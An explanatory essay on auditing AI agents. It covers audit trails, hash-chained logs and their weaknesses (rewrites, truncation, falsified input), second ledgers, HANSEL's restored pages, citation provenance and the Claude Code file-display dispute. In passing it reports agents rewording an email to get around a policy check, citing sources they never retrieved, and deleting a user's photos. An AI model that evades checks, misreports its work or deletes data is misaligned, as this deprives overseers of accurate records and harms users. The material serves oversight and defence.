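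An ordinary cross-check misses an error when both models agree on it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for ways to detect such errors. It pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The owner could try something similar by asking the checker, in separate conversations, whether the teapot refusal followed her policy and whether it broke it. Two yeses would reveal a problem. But a model that consistently counts from the wrong date would answer yes to one question and no to the other, so this test would miss its error.

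People also tend to miss the dangerous commands that software misses. Anthropic's automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the people who saw them refused only six, or about 5%. That is well below their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, so the commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding a tired person after a good automated check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

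A person is more useful checking the checker than checking every record, and has far less to read. The owner could add 20 made-up complaints with wrongful refusals to a copy of the table and count how many the checker finds. She could also read a random sample of the records it passed. If she finds a refusal counted from the order date, both systems have made the same mistake, and a third AI might make it too. She needs a route to the records that neither system controls, but she might use it for only an hour a month. When a lot is at stake in a decision, she would want to look at the record itself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

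### Checking on behalf of other people

Most people never inspect a restaurant kitchen or read a company's invoices, but they benefit because inspectors and auditors do. A low rate of checking can be enough if the people who check can get an error corrected for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people read the same published summary, 1% of them open the source, and half of those would notice a mistake in the summary. About 50 people would find it, and one complaint to the publisher might get it fixed.

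AI answers make this harder because so many of them are private. The Monday report has one reader, and if she doesn't check it, nobody else will. An AI system may also word its answer differently for each person who asks, so correcting it in one conversation doesn't correct it in the others. When people click on a source, as they do in 1% of visits, they therefore protect other readers much less than they would by doing the same on a newspaper's website.

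Experts can still help when many people use the same system. If 5,000 shops run the same complaints agent and it miscounts dates in all of them, an auditor who finds the fault in one shop can report it to the maker, who can fix it everywhere. A journalist could compare the refusals that customers of different shops received and notice the pattern, and a regulator could require the maker to repay those customers. Similarly, when 22 public broadcasters evaluated how AI assistants answer news questions, a small number of journalists tested products that millions of people use.

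These experts need the records even more than the owner does, because they have no memory of the events. They too are subject to automation bias. They can't replace her, since an outside auditor would be unlikely to notice a mistake that came from her unusual instructions.

The customer could also do the checking, and in the teapot case he is probably the best person for it. He knows when the parcel arrived, he stands to lose £42, and he has only one decision to read. If the refusal email gives no reason except that his complaint was outside the return period, he may assume that the shop is right. If it also shows that the shop counted 35 days from 1 September, he can reply that the teapot didn't arrive until the 9th.

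## Audit trails of what an agent did

If the customer replies that his teapot arrived on the 9th, the owner has to work out why her agent refused him. She may be doing this in November, after the agent has handled several hundred more complaints and someone has edited the row. She needs an audit trail, a record of actions kept in time order that lets someone else reconstruct what happened. The execution log is the natural place to start, but a log that helps a programmer find a bug may not contain enough to settle a dispute.

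### One entry for the refused refund

An audit trail has to answer who did what, on whose authority, with what information and with what effect. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action, in addition to a time and an entry number. For the call that refused the teapot refund, the fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
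| Proposed action | Mark the teapot complaint "refused", reason "outside return period" |
| Rule check | Refusals under £50 need no approval (shop rules, version 3): allowed |
| Human approval | None |
| Command that ran | The exact instruction to the shop software, 6 October, 10:42 |
| Effect | Row changed from "open" to "refused" |
| Information used | Customer's message of 6 October; order lookup: ordered 1 September, delivered 9 September |
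| Software versions | Model, complaints agent and refund tool |
| Who delegated the task | The owner's standing instructions; no other agent |

A stranger to the shop could tell from this entry that the refusal broke the 30-day rule, but only because the entry includes the delivery date. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log holds. An entry that reads "order lookup, succeeded" but omits the order number and dates is similarly useless to the owner.

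Failed attempts belong in the trail too. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check that blocks an agent's email. The agent rewords the email, and a person approves the second version. If the log contained only the email that was sent, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked properly or found a way around the policy. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software writes one entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails, so even an action that crashes halfway leaves a trace.

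An agent's own log is not enough to establish that a person authorised an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that tells its clients a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the firm's policy also requires an approval for that recipient and document on the separate server that issues permissions, and the server has none. The click proves only that the agent's own software registered a confirmation under somebody's account. If the shop owner approves refunds in a chat window, other software should record her approval with the customer and the amount, because a record that reads only "refund approved" would cover £420 as well as £42.

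### The software's log and the model's own account

The table has no field for the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because reasoning varies between models and versions and may contain private information, and because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

An international group of AI companies, government institutes and researchers that met in Singapore in May 2026 made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during its work and afterwards. The group asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and the model's reasoning, including rejected plans, and to build interfaces where end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf.

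The model's reasoning could save the owner a lot of time. If the model wrote "ordered 1 September, 35 days ago, so too late", she would find the mistake in one line. But the reasoning is weaker evidence than the software's log. The software logs a call because it ran the call, whereas a model can write that it examined a photograph without opening one. It can also give a convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its decision. If the two accounts disagree about which calls ran, the owner should rely on the software's log.

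Readers easily confuse an agent's own statements with independent evidence of what it did. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had agents do 14 programming tasks, then asked three AI models to work out from the records what had gone wrong and quote their evidence. The models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of the main set of runs. But only 69%, 41% and 48% of their quotations came from sources such as tool output rather than the agent's own words. The models overestimated these shares by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points.

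The software around the model can also keep a misleading log. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the software rejected them, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one company's model. The rejected calls never ran, so the log was still accurate about what the agent did, but it omitted what the model had tried to do. Of 365 unaltered records from five agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

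### How a hash chain reveals changes

Even a complete entry is of little use in a dispute if someone could have changed it unnoticed. Most proposals make changes detectable with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The usual function, SHA-256, turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

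*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic method for making a log tamper-evident. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, and stores both hashes with the entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. To check the log, a program repeats the calculations and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

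A toy version with two-digit hashes is small enough to work through by hand. A number stands for the text of each entry. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash) + (entry's number), and the first entry uses 1 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Number for its text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looked up the order | 17 | 01 | 24 |
| 2. Refused the refund | 42 | 24 | 10 |
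| 3. Emailed the customer | 58 | 10 | 28 |
| 4. Sent the Monday report | 23 | 28 | 19 |

For entry 2, the sum is 7 × 24 + 42 = 210, so the hash is 10. Suppose someone later changes "refused" to "refunded", and the number for the text becomes 45. The checker now calculates 7 × 24 + 45 = 213 and expects 13, but the log contains 10. The forger can replace the 10 with 13, but then entry 3 should have the hash 49 instead of 28. If the forger corrects that as well, entry 4 should have 66 instead of 19. (With two-digit hashes, the forger could also look for a false text whose number is 142, which gives the same hash as 42. SHA-256 makes such a search hopeless.)

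A forger who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the forged chain will pass the check. But it will end in 66 rather than the original 19, so anyone who wrote down the 19 beforehand, somewhere the forger can't reach, will notice. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, warns that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparison with an outside copy of the latest hash.

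Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. If someone deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) makes the same point about its own log and has the checker get the latest hash and entry count from a separate source. An attacker could also delete the whole log or start a new one. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposal for robots controlled by language models, points out that the interval between outside copies determines how much recent history can vanish unnoticed. The owner could have her software email the latest hash and entry count to her accountant every night. A forger could then rewrite at most the current day's entries without leaving evidence.

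Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses on an artificial log of 10,000 entries. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Storing a combined hash for every batch of 100 entries closed that gap. They did not detect a complete, internally consistent alternative history until they compared it with hashes published outside the system.

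The batches use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole batch. In a batch of four, someone who has entry 2 needs only the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4 to confirm that entry 2 belongs to the batch. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports tests in which such a proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The owner could therefore prove to the teapot customer that his entry is in the log without showing him anyone else's complaint.

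### What a valid chain can miss

A hash chain protects an entry only once the software has written it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a chain to the log of a programming agent called aider and making the software falsify the log as it ran. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14, and all 28 chains passed the check.

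Zhao proves that no method of reading the log can make up for events missing from it, for much the same reason that nobody can recover separate records from an average. Suppose there are two possible versions of October in the shop. In both, the agent's log lists the same 480 complaints, all handled correctly, but in the second the agent also refused a valid claim without logging it. The logs are identical, so anyone who concludes from the log alone that the agent followed the rules will be wrong about the second version. The owner can tell the two apart only with a record the agent doesn't write, such as her inbox, which would hold 480 complaints in the first version and 481 in the second.

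A log can contain false information even if nobody has tampered with it. If the courier's driver found nobody at home on 4 September but marked the teapot as delivered, the agent would receive the wrong date and the chain would preserve it. An auditor would count 32 days and approve the refusal.

A call's actual effect may also differ from the one logged. For example, the payment company might accept an instruction to refund £42 and later find that the customer's card has expired. The log would still list the refund as successful, much as the agent's log in the failed pizza order listed an item that was missing from the cart.

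### Comparing the log with a second record

Dai and colleagues therefore added a second record, a ledger kept outside the agent's software. It recorded every exchange with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared the ledger with the agent's own log. Anything only in the ledger was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was an addition or a rewrite.

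The comparison found all 28 falsehoods that the hash chains had missed. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed their rules before the runs, then altered 66 records in one place each. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 untouched records, it reported no false additions, and the only omissions it reported were SWE-agent's real ones. Readers without a second record did much worse in a similar test with 115 altered records. The AI reader that raised the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the alterations, and the majority verdict of three human readers was right for 37%.

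The ledger can also receive false input. In another experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or its log, so the ledger's copy of the exchange contained the same false result. But the ledger had separately logged the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. The code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide. Tasks in the study lasted at most seven minutes, and the alterations were artificial, so the ledger may miss more in ordinary use.

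Agent software does not normally keep a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software itself. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and found none that did. Three had only a log that the framework itself wrote, which allowed additions but not deletions. The other 13 had no such log.

The shop is in a better position than most programming projects because other companies already keep records of much of what its agent does. The email provider has the complaints, the courier has the delivery dates and the payment company has the refunds. Every complaint in the inbox should have an entry in the agent's log, and the refunds in the log should match the payment company's records. The shop could compare these each week in a spreadsheet.

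The owner needs more evidence for some claims than for others. In Zhao, the records can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. One wrongful refusal contradicts the claim that the agent followed the return policy throughout October. To support that claim, the owner would need evidence that the log covers every complaint and that the agent decided each one correctly. If she has lost a week's delivery dates, she should mark that week's refusals as undecided, not as violations.

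Even if every outside record matches the teapot's entry, a person or program still has to compare the dates with the policy to check the agent's arithmetic.

### How the proposed systems performed

The idea of logging agents for outside scrutiny is a few years old. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) by Alan Chan and others, which Nian and colleagues discuss, classified the kinds of visibility needed to oversee agents and outlined ways to provide them, but did not include a complete audit system. Later work has added working software and measurements.

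*Auditable Agents* reports that an automated scan found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects. The scan rated 269 of them critical, and 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine logging, and a project could have security flaws and still keep good records.

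Aegis checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person, and adds a signed, hash-chained entry to a log. The median delay is 8.3 milliseconds, so the 360 calls the shop's agent makes each week would take about three seconds longer in total. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The same error rate in the shop would mean about four needless interruptions a week, which would probably bother the owner more than the delay.

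Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete and verifiable history of what agents do on their own computers. His program, PunkGo, records about 400 actions a second, far more than one person's agent needs. When he changed the third of five log entries without going through PunkGo, the log failed verification, as it should. In another test, he submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo rejected the five that were outside the agent's permissions and logged only the other 15.

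PunkGo's history is therefore less complete than the right Zhang proposes would require. An owner would want to know that her agent had tried and failed five times to open her bank records. Zhang mentions logging rejected attempts as a possible extension. PunkGo also records what the agent claims to have done without checking that it happened. Someone with full control of the computer, usually the user if it is a personal one, could rewrite the history. The log may convince the user of what her agent did, but a customer in a dispute with her would have reason to want a copy she doesn't control.

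Agent Flight Recorder publishes the hash of each batch of log entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The content of the entries stays private. The researchers estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Nearly all the tests used artificial data, apart from 38 events from real programming sessions and 100 transactions on a trial network. The system doesn't try to ensure that every action reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend the blockchain mainly for organisations that can't agree on a neutral party to hold the hashes. For a dispute over a small purchase, such as a teapot, emailing the hashes to an accountant each night should be enough.

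### Volume, storage and privacy

Even developers can find raw execution logs too wordy for diagnosing problems, according to research cited in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). Dividing a log into separate fields makes it easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 results, only one of which was right. Searching the field for rule checks returned that result alone. The researchers designed both the incidents and the questions, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

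Software can also turn the log into a readable report. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a fixed process for this, which produced reports substantially more faithful to the log than those from a model simply asked to write one. The owner would again be reading a summary, but she could check it if each statement cited the number of the log entry it was based on.

A small business needs little storage for its audit trail. Agent Flight Recorder needs 512 bytes per entry, so a year of the shop's tool calls, about 18,700 of them, would take less than 10 megabytes. Large companies would need far more. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same figure to estimate that a million agent runs a day, each with a thousand entries, would produce about half a terabyte of audit records daily. These figures cover mostly hashes, labels and references.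 Messages and photographs need additional space, and so does a second record used to check the first. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' main test took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Like the nightly copy of the complaints table, an audit trail is worth stealing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, also warn that detailed logs can expose what workers do. If the owner's assistant settles complaints alongside the agent, the trail may record his working day minute by minute.

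Encryption reduces the risk. In Agent Flight Recorder, the chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name, while the software encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so the owner could give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. This protection fails if a court orders the owner to hand over the key that the software uses to derive a whole batch of entry keys.

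Keeping a permanent log also conflicts with deleting personal data. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that a similar method, destroying the encryption keys, may or may not satisfy data protection law, partly because the remaining details could still identify someone. Erasure also limits what the owner can prove. If she erases the content after 60 days and the customer complains again in January, she can show that her agent decided something about his order on 6 October, but not which dates it used. She needs to keep the content for at least as long as customers can dispute a decision.

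### Who gets to see the trail

There is little public information about what current products log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related items. For many agents sold to businesses, the Index could not establish whether anyone can monitor individual execution logs, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *MIT*. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached their limit. The survey covers products from 2025, and some companies may keep good logs without publishing the details. It does not show how many products let users read a full list of what an agent did, as the Singapore principle calls for.

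Shi and DiFranzo looked for a wider set of protections in 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described logs or similar traces. Only six clearly described a check before an important action, and only two clearly described a way to undo or repair its effects. Just one clearly described a way for people to challenge the action, and it was general work on AI design that did not describe an agent. A single researcher classified the documents, which were not a random sample, and many other documents mentioned these protections vaguely. Still, logs appeared far more often than the other protections, which fits with most logs being meant to help developers find faults and measure performance.

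The Singapore principle would help the shop owner, who is the agent's end user, but not necessarily her customer. He never chose to deal with an agent and has no account where he could inspect its work. He doesn't need the full log, which contains other people's complaints. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each group its own view of the same record, with a shared reference number. The customer's view might show the decision about his teapot, the rule and dates behind it, and the name of someone who can reverse it. If he quotes the reference number in his reply, the owner can open the right entry without asking the agent to find it.

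## Routes from an agent's answer back to its sources

The owner can use the reference number in a customer's email to open the matching log entry without searching, but most of what her agent writes has no such number. When she reads on Monday that 12 refusals fell outside the return policy, she needs an escape hatch, a control that opens the records behind the agent's statement. Designers have developed several kinds, and in some of them the agent still chooses much of what she sees.

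### Seven designs compared

The most familiar way to get from an agent's answer back to its source is a link. The agent picks the page, and the website supplies its content. But Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) point out in *HANSEL* that if the agent sorted a list by price and filtered it by place, someone who follows the link may get the whole list in its usual order.

Expandable detail puts the agent's steps under a short line that the owner can open. "Checked 12 refusals" might open into 12 order lookups with their dates. The agent has no control over this detail if the software fills it in from the execution log, but if a model writes it, the owner is only reading a longer summary.

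A screenshot preserves a page as it was, which helps if the price has changed since. But the owner can't scroll down or click in a screenshot to find the delivery date. If the agent visited 40 pages, someone also has to pick which screenshots to show her.

When an agent reports a total, the software can display the query that produced it. If the agent wrote the query and used the wrong date, this helps only an owner who reads the date condition and notices the error.

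A restored page reopens the website with the agent's search terms and filters in place, so she can change them. She can also ignore the agent's answer and start from the records, either in a separate read-only view of the complaints or in a file the shop software exports every night.

| Design | What the agent chooses | How the teapot mistake could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | The page | The link leads to the return policy, not the order |
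| Expandable detail from the log | Nothing | The detail lists the lookup but leaves out the dates |
| Screenshot | Often the page and the moment | The delivery date is further down the page |
| Query behind a figure | The condition, if it wrote the query | The owner runs the query without reading it |
| Restored page | The steps that the software repeats | The page opens with the order date highlighted |
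| Read-only view | Nothing, except in columns it filled in | The owner reads only the reason column |
| Exported file | Nothing, if other software writes the file | The export drops the delivery date |

The read-only view and the exported file give the owner the most independence, but she still needs order numbers in the report to find the right row. If the agent omits an order, she can find it in the full list.

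### How HANSEL restores an agent's pages

Zhang and colleagues studied how much of an agent's work a person needs to see to check it. They used logs of agents attempting 96 web tasks from two public test sets. Two researchers reviewed all 1,177 steps, which took about 20 hours, and marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify the answer. Search terms, filters and prices counted, but scrolling, failed attempts and pages that blocked the agent did not. On average, an agent took 12.26 steps per task, of which 3.09 were evidence, and visited 5.18 pages, of which 2.20 contained evidence.

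HANSEL tries to find those pages automatically. It first converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It then groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page. A language model, GPT-5.4, uses the user's request, the agent's answer and the list to pick the pages that led to the answer and the text or settings that matter on each. HANSEL then opens the live pages in its own window, repeats the agent's clicks and filters, and highlights the selected items in red.

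In one task, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. HANSEL restores the results page with the wrong place name highlighted and the student filter and price sorting still applied. The user can correct the place and see the right answer without repeating the rest of the search.

The researchers compared the model's selection with their own. Of the pages the model selected, 80.2% were evidence (its precision). It found 86.3% of the 211 evidence pages (its recall), missing about 29. If it misses pages independently, an answer that depends on two pages will have both displayed only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers also rejected 86 of the 532 highlighted items as irrelevant or not visible on the page. In some cases the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page.

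Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. Both displays included the agent's step-by-step log. Participants had five minutes per answer, could search the web, and could submit a correction.

| Outcome | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct final answer | 167.7 seconds | 130.4 seconds |
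| Effort when the final answer was correct (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Confidence in the final answer (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the small gain in accuracy was not. Participants still left nine of the 28 wrong answers uncorrected, yet they became much more confident, as did the people who used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist. The study was small. A researcher also watched every session and had asked for correct answers, so participants probably checked harder than they would at home.

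The agents' four mistakes also suited HANSEL. They involved a wrong filter, a wrong sort order, a wrong place or a misjudgement of what was on a page, all of which a restored page can show. Restored pages help less when the answer is wrong because the agent never visited the page that mattered.

### When a second model selects the evidence

HANSEL gives people only partly direct access to the records. The website supplies the page, and the user can remove a filter, search for something else or leave. But a model selects which pages to open, using the agent's own log and answer.

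That model has instructions to keep the path that led to the answer and discard abandoned plans and blocked pages. This shortens the display, but a checker may need the discarded material. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, for example, a display without the failed search for a child's price would omit the reason to doubt the total. If an agent saw a cheaper apartment on one page and then gave up on that website, the model might drop the page as part of an abandoned plan.

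Highlighting can also steer people towards the agent's mistake. For the teapot, a system like HANSEL would open the order and mark 1 September in red because the agent used that date. The delivery date might be just below it, unmarked. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, and accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were right.

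HANSEL also seems to have changed how people began their checks. With source links, participants began ten of their 42 successful checks by going straight to a browser to do the task themselves, which is the most independent check available. With HANSEL, they began none of their 46 successful checks that way. They were faster with HANSEL partly because they built on the agent's work.

An empty HANSEL display can still be informative. One agent answered a question about the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a Philadelphia museum from "domain knowledge", without visiting a page that supported its answer. HANSEL would have no pages to show, so the user would know to look up the bar.

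HANSEL is therefore most useful as a quick way into the records. It would be safer if it also showed how many pages it had left out and listed them by a fixed rule. An owner who saw "2 of 14 pages" could open a few of the other 12.

### Citations that hide an AI-written source

Even a working link to a real document can be misleading about provenance, the chain of sources and steps that produced a statement. In *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), the designer Hector Ouilhet Olmos describes an example from Alicia, a personal agent he has built and used since January 2026. Alicia gave an answer in Spanish that cited his notes on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the music producer Rick Rubin. Both notes existed, but Alicia had not retrieved either of them for that answer.

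Alicia had retrieved an essay it had written earlier, which combined ideas from Damasio, Rubin and one of Ouilhet Olmos's notes and linked to each source. In the new answer, Alicia translated the essay's claims, copied two of its links and left out the essay. One claim was that courage requires vulnerability because a person has to feel the body's fear signal instead of suppressing it. The Damasio note contained only details of a book and one broad sentence, also written by Alicia, about feeling and self-knowledge, with no mention of courage.

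Someone who clicked on the link would find a real note on a related subject and might look no further. Ouilhet Olmos had to trace the retrieval to discover that the interpretation, which the answer had presented as a neuroscientist's, came from an AI called Alicia.

He then had a data scientist review 33 citations from his tests. In 20 of them, Alicia had cited a document it hadn't retrieved, by way of one it had. The retrieved document supplied the whole claim in 16 of these and part of it in four. The reviewer had excerpts from 15 of the 20 cited documents, and only two of those excerpts fully supported the claim. Of 12 citations to documents Alicia had retrieved, five had no support in the excerpt.

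These figures come from three prompts and one person's private notes, a single reviewer made the judgements, and the material isn't public. They don't show how often other agents do this, but any agent that reads summaries written by agents could make the same mistake. In the shop, the agent that writes the owner's phone briefing reads only the Monday report. If it copies a link to the complaints table from that report, the owner will assume the agent looked at the table.

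Ouilhet Olmos proposes attaching an "evidence contract" to each claim. It would record which document supplied the claim, who wrote that document, which source the answer credits, whether the agent retrieved that source and whether the source supports the claim. For the sentence about courage, it would list an essay by Alicia as the document that supplied the claim, and the Damasio note as a source two steps away that Alicia had not opened.

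The surrounding software could supply part of this without relying on the model, because it has a record of which documents it passed to the agent. It could block citations to anything else, so the phone briefing could link only to the Monday report. This would penalize some honest writing. One of Alicia's answers first credited "the vault's synthesis" and then named the sources behind it, which is what a reader needs. Ouilhet Olmos's automatic audit gave that answer no credit, because it counted only links in brackets.

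### Unclear sources in 695 incidents

Unclear provenance also appears in public reports of harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two databases of AI incidents and found 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which could overlap. In 224 incidents, people could not tell where information came from, whether an AI had generated it, or whether a person had checked it.

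Of these, 184 happened when a person was involved at every step, typically reading what a chatbot wrote. In one, ChatGPT made up whole articles and attributed them to the *Guardian* and its reporters. A reader could have looked for the articles on the newspaper's website. The other 40 involved agents that did more on their own. Amazon, for example, created listings for independent shops without their knowledge, using details collected from their websites, and some listings had the wrong price or stock. The listings looked ordinary, so shoppers had no reason to suspect that the sellers hadn't written them.

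Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover reported incidents and do not measure how often failures occur. The count may be lower for more independent agents partly because journalists have more difficulty discovering their failures. An invented newspaper article is easy to expose, but only someone who can inspect what the agent retrieved can see a missing step like Alicia's essay.

Another 38 incidents involved limited visibility, where people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. A link in the agent's final report would have come too late to save the photographs, so some routes to the record need to be available while the agent is working.

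### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

In February 2026, programmers argued about how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reports which files it has read. It used to list each file by name. Anthropic then replaced the names with counts such as "Read 3 files", and users who wanted the names had to change a setting or open a more detailed view.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the decision on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. When Claude Code launched, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained about the amount of output. Many terminals were also slow to display long text. Cherny wanted to show the most relevant information first and let people open the rest. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and he wrote that most users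 preferred it, though he gave no figures.

Many of the programmers who replied wanted only the file names, not more detail in general. One chief technology officer said that words such as "payment" occur in unrelated parts of a large company's code, so an agent can easily start in the wrong place. He watched the file names for the first few seconds, stopped the agent if it was lost, and otherwise moved on to other work. He could not do this when the screen showed only "Read 3 files". Another user had seen Claude Code open the file that held his login key, and had reported it to Anthropic. He learned of the problem only because the file name was on the screen, though others rightly objected that nobody should rely on spotting one line to protect a key.

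The strongest objection to showing details only on demand came from the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who uses a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen. He hears every line in turn and can't skim past the ones he doesn't need, as sighted users can. File names had given him about the right amount of information. Now, he wrote, his choices were "no information" or "all information", because the detailed view also included the agent's reasoning and whole files.

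Cherny replied that the team had changed the "verbose" setting so that it now added the file names and little else. The team moved the fuller output to a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O. This technically met the request, but it confused people who knew the old setting, and at least one user had scripts that depended on it. Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed the setting. The screen-reader user asked whether anyone on the development team used a screen reader, but Cherny did not answer.

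Anthropic's changelog for 17 February (2026) also lists a change to what Claude Code shows while reading or searching. The current file or search term now appears beneath the collapsed line, so someone who watches the first few seconds can again see where the agent is looking. In March, Sébastien Hinderer asked other blind users to comment on a different fault, that screen readers could not easily follow the program's cursor (*Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*). Anthropic had closed and locked three earlier reports. It did not introduce a screen reader mode until July, according to its *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026* (2026).

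Other parts of the display have become shorter. A view added in April groups the user's request, a summary of the tools used and the final response, according to Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Claude Code v2.1.97* (2026). Calls to outside services collapse by default into lines such as "Called slack 3 times"; according to Anthropic's documentation, Ctrl+O expands them. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reports later complaints that new versions no longer displayed the model's reasoning. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, attributed developers' worries about control to poor communication, not a lack of controls.

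Wu had once needed the details herself. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, she recalled watching the first version's every step and asking whether it had checked this file or that one. As agents improve, users have less reason to do this, and a default that suited the first version may well be tiresome now. But Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* describes a rival agent that shows all tool output by default, and keeps errors and requests for confirmation visible even in compact mode.

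None of this let the model choose to hide a file. Amplifying's *claude code hardcoded vendors* found a fixed list of 489 tool names in Claude Code's leaked source code, and the software collapses the output of those tools. This rule is predictable, unlike an agent's choice of what to report, and users can open the full view to see what the rule hid. The Claude Code users had lost convenience more than independence, except for the screen-reader user, who couldn't practically use the full view.

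The dispute also showed that an update can make a route harder to use without closing it. Like these programmers, who didn't control their terminal display, the owner doesn't control the design of her complaints screen. If the maker of the shop software puts the delivery date two more clicks away, she will probably check it less often.

### Who pays for a screen that few people open

Software makers have to test a screen on different phones and browsers, keep it working with screen readers, translate it and update it whenever the database changes. If most customers rely on agents, a company may doubt that this work is still worth paying for.

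Suppose the complaints screen costs £200,000 a year to maintain and 20,000 shops use the software, so £10 of each shop's yearly subscription pays for the screen. If only 400 shops still open it, it costs £500 a year for each shop that uses it, and a manager who looks at usage figures may decide to remove it. But the other 19,600 shops also benefit from being able to open it when a customer disputes a refund, just as people benefit from insurance even when they haven't made a claim. Judging the screen by clicks will undervalue it, since one click a year might uncover a mistake that affects hundreds of customers.

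In the longer discussion below Boris Cherny's post, one user argued that if Claude is as good as its marketing suggests, Anthropic could easily use it to maintain three display modes. Writing the code is probably getting easier, but extra modes still need testing and give users more to learn, which may be why Cherny wanted to avoid overly specific settings. A product manager in the discussion worried that designers often remove information to simplify a product without understanding why its users valued it.

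A company could also replace its old interface with a simple table viewer that reads the complaints through the same API it has to maintain for agents. The viewer would have to list every row, sort and filter the rows, open any of them in full, and display exactly what the API returns, without a model in between. It wouldn't need charts or a different layout for each task. The owner would find it less comfortable to use than the old interface, but it would still show her what she needs to check a refusal.

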